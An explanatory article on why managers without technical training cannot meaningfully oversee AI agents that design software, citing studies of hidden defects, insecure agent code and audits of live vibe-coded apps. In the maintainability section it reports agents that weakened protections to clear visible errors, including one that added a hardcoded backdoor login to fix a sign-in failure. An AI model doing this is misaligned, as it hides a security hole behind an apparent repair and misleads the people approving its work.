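# How managers lose the ability to oversee AI agents working outside their expertise

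## The project manager, the agent and what oversight requires

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code, with little human direction. People now use agents for work that once required a specialist, including software design. Someone still has to approve the agent's proposals, and that person may have no training in the relevant field. Oversight means checking an agent's proposals and actions, with the power to correct, reject or stop them. An approver from outside the field has that power but lacks much of the knowledge needed to use it well.

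Suppose a company wants a portal where customers can book appointments online. The project manager is responsible for the schedule and budget, and she has never programmed. She describes the portal to an agent and asks for designs. The agent returns several, each with a technical description, a diagram, a delivery time and a price. She reads all of it, compares the designs by delivery time and price, and approves one.

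The project manager is an outside manager, meaning that she answers for a technical decision without training in the field it belongs to. She can judge a proposal's delivery time and price unaided, so these are her visible criteria. She needs help to judge its hidden qualities, which are scalability, security and maintainability. Scalability is how well a system keeps working, and how much it costs to run, as users and data grow. Security is how well it stops people from reading, changing or destroying anything they have no right to. Maintainability is how easily and safely people can understand, repair and change it later. A portal can be weak in all three and still look fine in a demonstration.

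### The agent and the design

An agent takes a goal and works towards it through many actions of its own, whereas a simple chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. For the portal, an agent might read the company's existing booking spreadsheet, look up the price of rented servers, write a trial program, run it, change course and only then present its proposals to the manager. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents produce these intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them.

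A software design, or architecture, is the set of decisions that give a system its structure. Some determine whether the system keeps its data in one database or several, and on the company's own machines or rented ones. Others determine who may read that data. A customer should see her own bookings and a receptionist should see the whole day's, so some part of the system has to enforce the difference. Others determine how the parts connect, for example whether a customer can still book when the outside payment service is slow. Structural decisions can be expensive to change later, just as moving a wall that holds up a roof costs far more than repainting one.

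Agents can now produce such designs. *TimeArch* (2026) presents a system in which several agents work through a design in stages, with points for human review. Its premise is that requirements, decisions, trade-offs, risks and test results must stay connected so that a reviewer can trace the reasoning from the customer's needs to the designer's choices. The evaluation tests feasibility, so it offers little evidence on how good the designs are, and *TimeArch* acknowledges that people must still review and interpret the output carefully.

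The quality of a design also depends on what the person asks for. *Context Before Code* (2026) is an experience report on two systems that developers built largely by vibe coding, in which an agent writes virtually all the code from a person's instructions and the person usually reads little of it. The developers got working prototypes quickly, but vague instructions often led to "locally correct but structurally incomplete" software. People had to make the structural decisions because those depended on knowledge of the setting. Two systems are too few to show how often this happens, but a manager from outside the field is likely to make requests that are vague in this way, because she does not know which technical constraints to state.

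### Four steps of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do and intervenes. Monitoring works only if the right information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. For someone who approves a design, the same work can be divided into four steps: knowing what matters, obtaining evidence about it, judging that evidence and acting on the judgement.

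Take a single question about the portal: can one customer read another customer's bookings?

- **Know what matters.** The manager has to realise that a portal can leak bookings in this way and that the design affects whether it will.
- **Obtain evidence.** She has to find the part of the design that sets the access rules, or have somebody log in as one customer and try to open another's booking.
- **Judge the evidence.** She has to tell whether the rule or the trial settles the question. A failed attempt through the booking page does not prove that every other route to the data is closed.
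- **Act.** She approves the design, sends it back or refuses it.

The manager still has the authority to approve the work or tell the agent to start again. But she has not been trained to ask about access between customers, so she does not look for evidence about it. If the agent included a page of access rules, she could read it but could not tell whether the rules were adequate. She can carry out all four steps for price and delivery time, which may be why the approval feels complete to her.

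Gaube and colleagues treat having the power to intervene and knowing when to intervene as separate requirements, and European law makes a similar distinction. *Article 26* of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". An agent that designs a booking portal would rarely count as high-risk, but the distinction is still useful because a manager's job title provides only the authority.

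An experiment shows how reviewers can fail at different steps. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of the programming language Python six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied automatic checks did not catch. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

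The researchers traced how far participants got in the 71 such tasks with a usable outcome.

| Step | What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| (Any extra effort) | Did something beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| Know what matters | Examined a risk that followed from the task's requirements | 40 |
| Obtain evidence | Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
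| Judge the evidence | Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Act | Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by reading and editing the code directly, for a total of 28. The largest drop is at the top of the table, where people checked the work without knowing what to check for. The tasks were short, the defects were planted, and difficulty varied widely, with participants fixing the defect 75 percent of the time in one task and 8 percent in another. The order of the steps would plausibly carry over to a booking portal, though the exact proportions would not. The manager also starts from a weaker position than the participants, all of whom could read some code.

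She lacks oversight competence, the knowledge needed to tell an acceptable proposal from an unacceptable one in the field concerned. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) illustrates this with a rubric for grading how well people understand a system they are responsible for. If the system is software, they must explain how it should behave, including in unusual cases and when it fails, and why it works. They must also state what was specified and what was actually delivered, and defend the testing, security and scalability. They fail if they cannot justify the important design decisions.

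That is a high standard, and a manager who approves a small internal tool would not need to meet all of it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a philosophical and legal analysis, makes the general point that the knowledge an overseer needs varies with the context. The manager needs to know enough to notice a design she should refuse, but she does not need to be able to write the code herself.

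Competence of this kind seems to come more from knowing the field than from practice with agents. Dissanayake and colleagues found that self-rated beginners in Python fixed 16.7 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The beginner group had only six people and the advanced group seven, so the trend deserves more weight than the individual figures.

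### Why attention is not enough

Some bad approvals are due to carelessness. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face a stream of permission requests stop looking closely at what they approve. They also describe automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Both can cause an expert to miss a problem they would otherwise have caught.

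The manager's difficulty is different because she lacks epistemic access, one of four things an effective overseer needs according to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. The others are causal power (the ability to change the outcome), self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains epistemic access as sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the system, the possible interventions and their consequences. Self-control includes keeping one's attention on the task, so a diligent manager who studies every page of a design she cannot assess has self-control but not epistemic access.

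The results in Dissanayake and colleagues support the same conclusion. Participants left 43 of the 71 hidden defects unfixed, although in 37 of those cases they had done more than the required check. In 34 of the 43 cases, they rated their certainty that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Effort mattered somewhat. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, though part of that gap may be the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it. Extra time also helps more when a person can read the code. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) recounts an earlier observation of a non-professional who was plainly trying, pasting 31 error messages in a row back to the AI as instructions.

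Distrusting the agent does not make up for missing expertise either. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 professionals using an agent for data analysis, notes that a sceptical novice may have to delegate more than she would like because she lacks the knowledge to provide useful oversight. Similarly, a manager can suspect that something is wrong with a design without knowing where to look.

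### Two kinds of loss

When a manager delegates work outside her field to an agent and nobody else reviews the result, no person with the expertise to judge the work takes part. This can happen on the first day anyone uses the agent, because the manager never knew how to assess a database design, rather than losing the skill over time. If she had commissioned the portal from an engineer, the engineer would have used their own expertise to judge the design.

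Technical people can be in the same position. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced developer who uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language. For *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) asked software developers at Microsoft what AI now let them do that they could not do before. Of the 331 responses they analysed, 36.9 percent described work that had previously been out of reach or impractical.

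The other loss is deskilling, in which people gradually lose a skill because a machine has taken over the work and they no longer practise it. An engineer who used to draw up designs and now mostly approves an agent's may become worse at spotting a bad one. Choudhuri and colleagues use the phrase "hollow orchestrators" for developers who end up approving work they can no longer judge. Their survey recorded what developers said about their own work and did not test anyone's judgement, so the phrase is best read as a warning about what could happen to some developers.

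Firms can lose competence too, even if no individual forgets anything. The rubric in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* has a middle grade for teams that can no longer answer important questions about a system because core contributors have left.

The two losses require different evidence. A single experiment can show whether people can judge work outside their field today, but showing that a skill has decayed requires measuring the same people, or the same firm, over time. One loss can also make the other worse. The manager could ask the company's senior engineer to review the agent's design, but that safeguard weakens if the engineer is out of practice and disappears if the company no longer employs one.

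### How common the situation is

Ma and colleagues report that 16.8 percent of workplace ChatGPT use involves people taking on work outside their occupation. They cite OpenAI's announcement *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026), which gives examples such as a small-business owner reviewing a contract and a marketer troubleshooting a website without waiting for a developer. The underlying analysis is in Chin and Richmond's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a report from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

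Chin and Richmond randomly sampled more than 800,000 work-related messages from US users whose occupations they knew. They used an AI model to match each message to an activity in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Generic tasks such as writing emails accounted for 61.5 percent of messages, tasks from the user's own occupation for 21.8 percent, and tasks historically associated with another occupation for 16.8 percent. Excluding generic messages, tasks from other occupations made up 43.5 percent. Engineering tasks made up 7.4 percent of the messages from people in other occupations.

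These figures show that people regularly seek AI help outside their own line of work, but they do not measure how often somebody approves a design she cannot judge. The analysis covers individual ChatGPT messages rather than projects that people handed to agents, so a quick question about an error counts as much as a request for a whole system. Project managers are not among the eight occupation groups, and the sample does not represent the whole US workforce. Chin and Richmond also did not observe whether the output was any good, whether anyone used it or whether a specialist reviewed it.

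Specialist review may be scarce in small organisations. In the report, among users with a typical volume of messages, the share from other occupations was 18.9 percent in workspaces with two to five ChatGPT seats and 16.3 percent in those with more than 100. Among the heaviest users, the share did not fall steadily as workspaces grew. Chin and Richmond suggest that people in small organisations may turn to AI because they have no specialist to delegate to. If so, they would also have no specialist to check the result.

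## Security, scalability and maintainability: what a demonstration does not show

In a typical demonstration of the booking portal, someone signs in with a valid account, picks a free appointment and gets a confirmation. The system holds only a handful of invented customers. The manager can see that the portal does what she asked for, but to judge its security, scalability and maintainability, she would also need to know whether it blocks visitors from doing things they shouldn't, how it performs when thousands of people use it at once, and how easily the company can change it.

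Programmers use functional tests as a more thorough kind of demonstration. These are small programs that check whether software does what was requested, such as sending a confirmation after each booking. Agents write and run many of these tests themselves. But a functional test covers a security rule or a limit on response time only if somebody thought to include it. Researchers can therefore measure part of what a demonstration misses by running functional tests and security tests on the same code and comparing the results.

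### Security

Suppose the portal shows each booking at a web address that ends in the booking's number. A customer looking at booking 1041 changes the address to 1042. If the server, the computer that holds the company's data, does not check whose booking that is, she sees a stranger's name, phone number and appointment. The demonstration hides this flaw because the presenter follows only the portal's links to his own bookings. If the engineer logs in as one customer and looks for another's booking, he or she will find the flaw only by entering the other address directly. Otherwise it stays hidden until a curious customer or an attacker does the same. Even then, the company may not notice, because the server has delivered a page as usual.

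Some security flaws don't show on screen. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in code that an agent wrote for Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The agent had to write the function that checks passwords at sign-in.

A well-built site stores a scrambled version of each password instead of the password itself. At sign-in, it scrambles whatever the visitor typed and compares the two. The scrambling is deliberately slow, to hinder anyone guessing passwords in bulk. Django does it even if nobody has registered the username, so that the refusal takes about as long as it would for a real account. Some accounts have no usable password, for example because the customer signs in through another company's service. The secure version of the function performs a dummy check for these accounts too, but the agent's version refused them immediately.

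The agent's function always returned the correct answer, but its response time leaked information. An attacker can submit a long list of email addresses, time the refusals and conclude that the fast ones belong to real accounts. Zhao and colleagues point out that such a list helps with targeted spam, phishing and credential stuffing (trying passwords stolen from other sites). Someone watching the sign-in page would see the same error message every time. To find the flaw, an engineer has to attempt sign-ins with different kinds of account and with unregistered names, then compare the response times.

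### How often working code is insecure

The Django task belongs to a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, which Zhao and colleagues built from 186 features of open-source Python projects. A human programmer had originally written each feature with a security flaw that was later repaired. The researchers removed the feature, had agents write it again from a description of what it should do, and tested the new code separately for function and security. The agent framework SWE-agent with the model Claude 4 Sonnet completed the most tasks, producing working code in 57.0 percent of them. Its code was both working and secure in only 11.8 percent, so 79.3 percent of its working solutions failed the security tests.

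Those models date from 2025. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer ones on 450 tasks derived from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. The task descriptions specified what the software should do but did not mention security. Five of the six models produced working code on about 90 percent of the tasks. The most secure, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure on 25.1 percent, and the others ranged from 16.4 to 24.7 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working code on 89.1 percent of the tasks and code that was both working and secure on 24.7 percent, so about 72 percent of its working solutions were insecure.

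The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the rise from 11.8 to 25.1 percent does not measure progress, but in both, passing the functional tests was a poor indicator of security. The newer benchmark comes partly from researchers who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and a Qwen model both helped write the tests and was one of the six models evaluated. It scored in the middle of the six, which gives some reassurance that the tests did not favor it.

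Neither benchmark shows how often agents write insecure code in ordinary software. Both include only features in which somebody had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases when they drew on public vulnerability records. A portal also contains plenty of code that has little to do with security. The results cannot show whether agents write less secure code than people do, because the original human code fails the security tests by design.

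Wu and colleagues set each problem in three sizes, from filling in a missing function to rebuilding a substantial part of the program. Agents completed fewer of the large tasks, but the share of working, secure solutions stayed level or rose. The researchers suggest that an agent filling a small gap may follow the surrounding code and repeat the original mistake, whereas one building a larger part chooses its own checks. So asking for a whole portal at once need not make it less secure than asking for it piece by piece.

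### Rules that the request leaves out

Agents did best on memory safety, which means keeping a program within the space reserved for its data. Wu and colleagues found working, secure code in 34.3 percent of those attempts and suggest that careful programming includes the necessary checks anyway. Rates were lower where the defence depends on a rule the request does not state. The table gives the results for five kinds of flaw, with an invented example of each from the booking portal.

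| Kind of flaw | Example in the booking portal | Working and secure attempts, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Text from the search box reaches the database as a command | 23.9 |
| Access control | A customer opens another customer's booking | 18.3 |
| Input validation | The portal accepts a booking with a negative price | 14.6 |
| Server-side request forgery | A visitor makes the server fetch a page from the company's private network | 2.4 |
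| Information exposure | The server sends phone numbers to every visitor's browser, although the page does not display them | 0.7 |

The lowest figure is one success in 144 attempts. Those attempts covered only eight vulnerabilities, so the exact percentage means little, but no model did well on them.

An agent can often tell from the code it is writing that it must not read an eleventh item from a list of ten. It is much harder to tell from a request for a booking portal whether receptionists at one branch may see another branch's bookings. The company has to decide that, but a manager from outside the field may not know to raise the question. The vague instructions in *Context Before Code* similarly left structural decisions open.

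A general request for security helps up to a point. Wu and colleagues reran four of the models with a sentence added to every task asking for a secure implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent. Two other models gained about 16 points each, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1. Information exposure and server-side request forgery still ranked near the bottom, presumably because a general request for security does not specify which data the company wants to withhold.

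More specific advice did not solve the problem for the older models. Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of security weakness each task was likely to lead to. The share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8 to 15.1 percent, while the share that worked, secure or not, fell slightly from 57.0 to 55.4 percent. When they asked the agent to predict the weaknesses itself, it listed about seven types per task but often missed the right one.

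Agents also tend to stop once their code works well enough to demonstrate. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B, a smaller model that writes less secure code, on the tasks from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* that both had completed with working code. The smaller model was less than half as likely to plan for the hidden security risk or test for it, and it tended to finish once the functional tests passed. This comparison shows only a correlation, but the researchers then trained the smaller model on examples that included security planning and testing. It produced more secure solutions than after training on a similar number of examples without those steps, which makes it more plausible that skipping them contributes to the security flaws.

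An agent can test its code extensively and still miss a security flaw. In one of the tasks from Wu and colleagues, the model Kimi-K3 had to write a service that imports data from an uploaded archive. It read eleven other files and built its own set of checks, which it extended from 27 to 33 after finding a problem with damaged archives. The service passed all 14 functional tests and failed all four security tests. It read the uploaded files with a setting that lets a file's author choose which program objects the server creates, which an attacker can exploit. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe setting for the same job. A portal that imports a company's old bookings from a file could have this flaw, and a demonstration of the import would not reveal it.

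### Flaws in applications already online

Benchmarks test what agents write in an experiment, whereas *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examines software that people had released. The researchers searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found 9,041 applications in which an agent had written at least 90 percent of the lines and made at least 90 percent of the commits, or saved changes. Of these, 984 were live web applications, and the researchers audited a random sample of 200 of them. AI auditors proposed possible flaws, and a flaw counted only if two researchers with security expertise both judged that an attacker could exploit it.

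The audit found at least one vulnerability in 91.0 percent of the applications. Broken access control, which includes the booking-number flaw, affected 64.0 percent. About three-quarters of the access-control flaws were in code that runs on the server, where people using the site would not see them. The researchers also traced how each flaw arose. They found that 55.5 percent broke a security rule that the application needed but the user's request did not state, which fits the benchmark results.

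Some of the flaws would have been easy to find. One application had a sign-in function that took an email address and a password but never checked the password. According to a comment in the code, the check was to be added once the database had a place to store passwords, but nobody added it. A demonstration with a correct email address and password would have worked, but anyone who typed a wrong password would have discovered the problem within seconds.

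Another application in the study, a platform for a healthcare provider, exposed a large volume of customer information because of broken access control. An outsider could also run commands on its server and take full control of it.

An earlier case concerns Lovable, a service that builds web applications from plain-language descriptions and reported more than eight million users in early 2026. As Deng and colleagues recount, an official vulnerability record from 2025, CVE-2025-48757, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, describes Lovable-generated sites whose databases let people read arbitrary user data without signing in. The databases lacked adequate row-level security, the rules that control who may read each row of a table.

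The booking portal could go wrong in the same way. Its bookings might sit in one large table, with a row for each appointment. When a customer opens her page, it fetches only her rows from the database, so everything looks right. But unless a rule on the server or in the database restricts each customer to her own rows, somebody could bypass the page and retrieve everyone's bookings.

Deng and colleagues selected the 200 applications by the share of work that agents had written, so the developers probably include experienced programmers as well as people who cannot code. The sample covers only open-source projects with traces of two tools, Lovable and Anthropic's Claude Code. The figures still describe the kind of product that a manager outside the field would receive, and they come from working sites that somebody considered good enough to release.

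To test how much the wording of a request matters, the researchers also recreated the situations behind 70 of the flaws and had an agent repeat the job under different conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. With a short request of the kind a non-expert might write, the flaw returned in 25.7 percent of runs. Adding that the code should be ready for production lowered the rate to 11.0 percent. A detailed request with technical instructions raised it to 45.7 percent. The researchers concluded from the logs that the agent had followed the instructions more literally and relied less on its own judgement about security. A manager who pastes in technical requirements she does not understand could therefore end up with a worse design than if she had described the portal in her own words.

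The middle model in the GPT-5.6 family and the strongest had nearly the same rates, 25.7 and 26.2 percent. Chance made a noticeable difference. The researchers ran every combination of flaw and condition three times, and in 22.0 percent of the combinations the flaw appeared in some runs but not others. A secure result from an agent last month is therefore limited evidence that the same request will produce a secure result today.

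### Comparison with code that people write

Human programmers make security mistakes too, so a fair assessment of agents has to compare the two. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) does this for everyday work, drawing on almost 18,000 sessions in which developers used coding agents on more than 700 public projects. The developers had installed a tool that records each session and tracks whether the person or the agent wrote each line of the resulting code. The researchers classed a session as vibe coding if the agent had written at least 99 percent of the lines the developer kept. Vibe coding made up 41.1 percent of sessions, and its share rose from under 20 percent in February 2026 to over 50 percent in recent months.

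To compare security, the researchers scanned each project with Semgrep, a static analysis tool, before and after every commit and counted the new warnings. Static analysis searches a program's text for patterns that often indicate a flaw, without running the program.

| Who wrote the code | New warnings per 1,000 added lines | Warnings removed per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|
| Person only | 0.12 | 0.04 |
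| Person and agent together | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Agent (vibe coding) | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Vibe-coded commits thus introduced about 3.8 times as many warnings per line as commits that people wrote alone. The median application in Deng and colleagues' collection has 8,254 lines. At the rates in the table, that much code would introduce about four warnings if an agent wrote it and about one if a person did. Code that people and agents wrote together had a warning rate close to the human rate, so using an agent does not by itself seem to cause the difference.

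The ratio should be treated with caution. Developers were not randomly assigned to a way of working, and they may choose vibe coding for new projects, unfamiliar tasks or kinds of software that attract more warnings. Any of these could account for part of the gap. The participants were open-source developers who had agreed to publish their sessions, and about 16 percent of the sessions came from a single project, which belongs to the company behind the recording tool.

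Static analysis is also an imperfect measure of security, because the number of warnings could overstate some dangers and understate others. A third of the new warnings came from a single rule about the scripts that build and publish software. The rule flags any script that refers to an outside component by a label whose owner can later attach it to different code. This is a real risk, but a very different one from a customer reading a stranger's booking. A search for suspicious patterns can also easily fail to detect that the code lacks a check it needs.

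Unlike the project manager, most of the people in SWE-chat can presumably read the code. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46 percent of their prompts. Claude Code, the agent in most of the sessions, stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns. If that is typical, a manager cannot count on the agent to ask her about the rules she left out.

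### Scalability

Suppose the portal has a page that warns staff about double bookings, and the agent designed it to compare every booking with every other one. For n bookings, this takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. With the 20 bookings in the demonstration, that is 190 comparisons, which a computer completes before anyone notices a delay. A few years later the portal holds 20,000 bookings, a thousand times as many, and the page has to make 199,990,000 comparisons, about a million times as many. At a million comparisons a second, it would take more than three minutes to load.

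A faster method sorts the bookings by starting time, then checks whether any two overlap by comparing each one with the next. For 20,000 bookings this takes roughly 300,000 steps, or less than a second at the same speed. With 20 bookings, both versions feel instant and show the same warnings.

An engineer can find the flaw with a load test. She fills a copy of the portal with as many bookings as the company expects to have in a few years, then runs a program that imitates hundreds of customers using it at once. Without such a test, the problem appears gradually, first as a slow page and later as complaints or a breakdown on a busy day. It can also raise costs, because the quickest remedy is often to rent a more powerful machine. In this example, a machine ten times as fast would still leave staff waiting 20 seconds.

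Other failures need only two people using the portal at the same time. One customer might move an appointment from Monday to Tuesday while another moves one from Tuesday to Monday. To prevent double bookings, the portal reserves each slot while it makes the change. If the first request reserves the Monday slot and the second reserves the Tuesday slot, each waits for the slot the other holds, and neither can finish. Programmers call this a deadlock, and a single presenter clicking through the portal cannot cause this one.

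Agents do produce such flaws. Wu and colleagues examined 20 failed attempts from each model and found that deadlocks and code whose running time grows with the square of the amount of data were among the main causes of failure for Qwen3.8-Max. Twenty attempts are too few to show how common such code is. The benchmark also scores code only on functional and security tests, so a slow solution that passes both would count as a success.

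The same attempts contained another problem, known as regular expression backtracking. A regular expression is a pattern for checking text, such as whether it looks like an email address. Some badly designed patterns make the program try every way of dividing up the text before rejecting it. Each extra character can double the number of possibilities, so twenty characters can mean about a million and thirty about a billion. Ordinary addresses pass quickly, so the form works in the demonstration. But a visitor who enters a carefully chosen address could keep the server busy long enough to shut out everyone else. Semgrep also flagged patterns that might allow this in the commits that Baumann and colleagues scanned. It counted them as security warnings, although the damage is that the portal stops responding.

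### Maintainability

Suppose twelve pages of the portal display bookings, and each has its own copy of the rule about who may see them. On the day of the demonstration, all the copies are the same. A year later, the company opens a second branch and wants receptionists to see only the bookings at their own branch. Someone has to find and change all twelve copies. If they miss one on a rarely used page, the portal keeps working, but that page still shows every booking. In a more maintainable design, all twelve pages would use one shared rule, which would need to be changed only once.

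The manager cannot tell these designs apart by using the portal, because they differ only in how the code is arranged. A practical test is to ask an engineer who did not build the system to make a small, realistic change. The time she needs, the number of places she has to edit and the things that stop working afterwards indicate how difficult future changes will be. Without such a test, the company finds out when it first needs a substantial change, which may be long after the manager has approved the design and the project has closed.

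The audit of live applications includes a real example of the missed copy, in which an agent added a check on access keys to a new part of an application but not to 11 older functions, which remained open to anyone. Deng and colleagues traced 110 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities, or 9.3 percent, to incomplete changes of this kind. Another 100, or 8.4 percent, arose when an agent fixed a visible error by weakening a protection. In one case, signing in had stopped working, and the agent got around the error by adding a second way in with a fixed username and password written into the code. This would have looked like a successful repair to someone who had asked for the error to go away.

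Incomplete changes and harmful repairs together account for 17.7 percent of the vulnerabilities. Later changes probably caused other problems too, because the study counted only security flaws and would have missed an edit that made the portal charge the wrong price. But the study does not show how many changes went well, or how often human programmers make the same mistakes. The applications were also young, with a median of 8.39 days between the first commit and the last, so most of the changes happened during initial development rather than in response to new needs years later.

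Evidence on whole organisations is less direct. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a review of research on agents in software development, discusses a 2025 study of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. Greater use of AI was associated with faster but less stable delivery, meaning that releases more often failed or needed repair. This could be because the code had become harder to change safely, or because teams had simply released more than they could check. Bhati stresses that an observational study cannot establish that AI caused the instability.

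Bhati also describes a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate that autonomous agents raised the number of commits by 180 percent, projects by 50 percent and releases by only 30 percent. They attribute the difference to the human work between writing code and releasing it, which has not sped up as much. Companies may be accumulating more code to maintain for every release, but the number of commits is not enough to show this, because developers may also be saving smaller changes more often.

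Whether later changes are safe depends partly on the tests that the agent leaves behind. A regression test repeats an earlier check after every change and fails if something that used to work no longer does. For the portal, one such test would sign in as a customer, request someone else's booking and fail if the server delivered it. Bhati cites a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues of the tests that agents write while repairing software. Many of these tests displayed what the program was doing without specifying what it should do. Such tests can help an agent understand a problem, but they don't warn anyone when a later change breaks something. The engineer who adds the second branch to the portal would then have to work out for herself which of the twelve pages to check.

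## Choosing a design on time and cost alone

It makes sense to compare proposals on price and delivery time when they are otherwise alike. When they also differ in ways the manager can't see, the company pays for the difference later. An invented example shows how a manager who compares only price and time can choose the design that costs more in the long run.

### Two designs over two years

Suppose the agent offers two designs. Design A takes 6 weeks and costs $40,000, while Design B takes 10 weeks and costs $70,000. The manager picks A, which seems to save 4 weeks and $30,000.

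An engineer would also ask what happens over the next two years. Suppose A has a 30 percent chance of a security breach that costs $200,000, and a 40 percent chance of needing a $90,000 rebuild because it cannot handle the number of customers. For B, the chances are 5 and 10 percent. The company will also want twelve changes, at $6,000 each in A and $3,000 each in B. The expected cost of an event is its cost multiplied by its probability, which gives the average cost over many companies in the same position.

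| Cost over two years | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $40,000 | $70,000 |
| Breach | 30% of $200,000 = $60,000 | 5% of $200,000 = $10,000 |
| Rebuild | 40% of $90,000 = $36,000 | 10% of $90,000 = $9,000 |
| Twelve changes | $72,000 | $36,000 |
| Expected total | $208,000 | $125,000 |

Design A's price is $30,000 lower than design B's, but its total cost is $83,000 higher on average. The manager compared only the prices, which make up 19 percent of A's expected total and 56 percent of B's.

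The numbers are invented, so it helps to see how much depends on each of them. If a breach cost nothing, A would still be $33,000 more expensive. If neither design suffered a breach or a rebuild, A would cost $112,000 and B $106,000, because B's cheaper changes make up for its higher price after the tenth change. But if getting the portal earlier is worth more than $20,750 a week to the company, A's four-week lead outweighs its extra $83,000 cost, and a manager who knew the risks might reasonably choose A.

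She may also never find out that she chose badly. If breaches and rebuilds are independent, there is a 42 percent chance that A will have neither in the two years. With neither, and with one change every two months, the company will have spent $76,000 on A after a year, compared with $88,000 if it had chosen B, so she would conclude at that point that she had saved money.

### What an expert review is worth

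Suppose the manager intends to approve A and considers paying an engineer to review both designs first. If the engineer discovers the risks in the table and the manager switches to B, the company saves $83,000 on average. If the engineer finds nothing wrong, the manager approves A and the review has not changed the outcome. The value of the review is the probability that it corrects her choice, multiplied by $83,000. A review that costs $5,000 pays for itself if that probability is above about 6 percent. If the probability is 25 percent, she should be willing to pay up to $20,750.

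Reviewers also make mistakes. Let q be the probability that the cheaper design really is worse by $83,000, d the probability that the engineer notices and the manager acts on it, and f the probability that the engineer wrongly rejects a cheap design that is just as good as the expensive one. A wrong rejection costs the $30,000 difference in price, ignoring the delay. Before the fee, the review is worth:

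q × d × $83,000 − (1 − q) × f × $30,000

With q at 25 percent, d at 80 percent and f at 10 percent, this comes to $16,600 − $2,250 = $14,350.

If the manager has promised the portal in six weeks and would approve A whatever the engineer said, the review has no value in this calculation. The engineer could still help by improving A. If extra access checks cost $10,000 and cut the chance of a breach from 30 to 5 percent, A's expected total would fall from $208,000 to $168,000, which is still more than B's.

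To decide whether to pay for a review, the manager needs a rough estimate of q, and she can't get one from the price and delivery time. Deng and colleagues found vulnerabilities in most of the live applications they audited, which suggests that a reviewer would often find something. Their audit doesn't show how often the finding would change a choice between two designs.

### Choosing among many proposals

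An agent can easily write ten or a hundred proposals instead of two. Whether the extra choice is an advantage depends on how a proposal's visible appeal relates to its hidden quality.

We can score each proposal on visible appeal and hidden quality. Visible appeal is higher when the price is lower and delivery is earlier, while hidden quality combines security, scalability and maintainability. We measure both in standard deviations (typical distances) from the average proposal. We assume that the scores are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and a straight line describes the relationship between them. Their correlation, r, ranges from −1 to 1, and if it is negative, more appealing proposals tend to have worse hidden quality.

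Under these assumptions, a proposal's hidden quality equals r times its visible appeal plus a random remainder that has nothing to do with its appeal. The manager picks the most appealing of n proposals. The remainder averages out to zero, so the expected hidden quality of her choice is:

r × (expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution)

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the expected maximum of n draws as n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx, where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The factor n is there because any of the n proposals could win, and Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that a proposal with appeal x beats the other n − 1.

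| Number of proposals | Expected appeal of the winner | Its expected hidden quality, r = −0.5 | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.28 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | −0.77 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

At r = −0.5, asking for more proposals lowers the expected hidden quality of the one the manager chooses. With ten proposals, it is below that of about 78 percent of all proposals, and with a hundred, it is below that of about 89 percent. But the price and delivery time of her choice keep improving, so she would have good reason to think that the wider search had helped.

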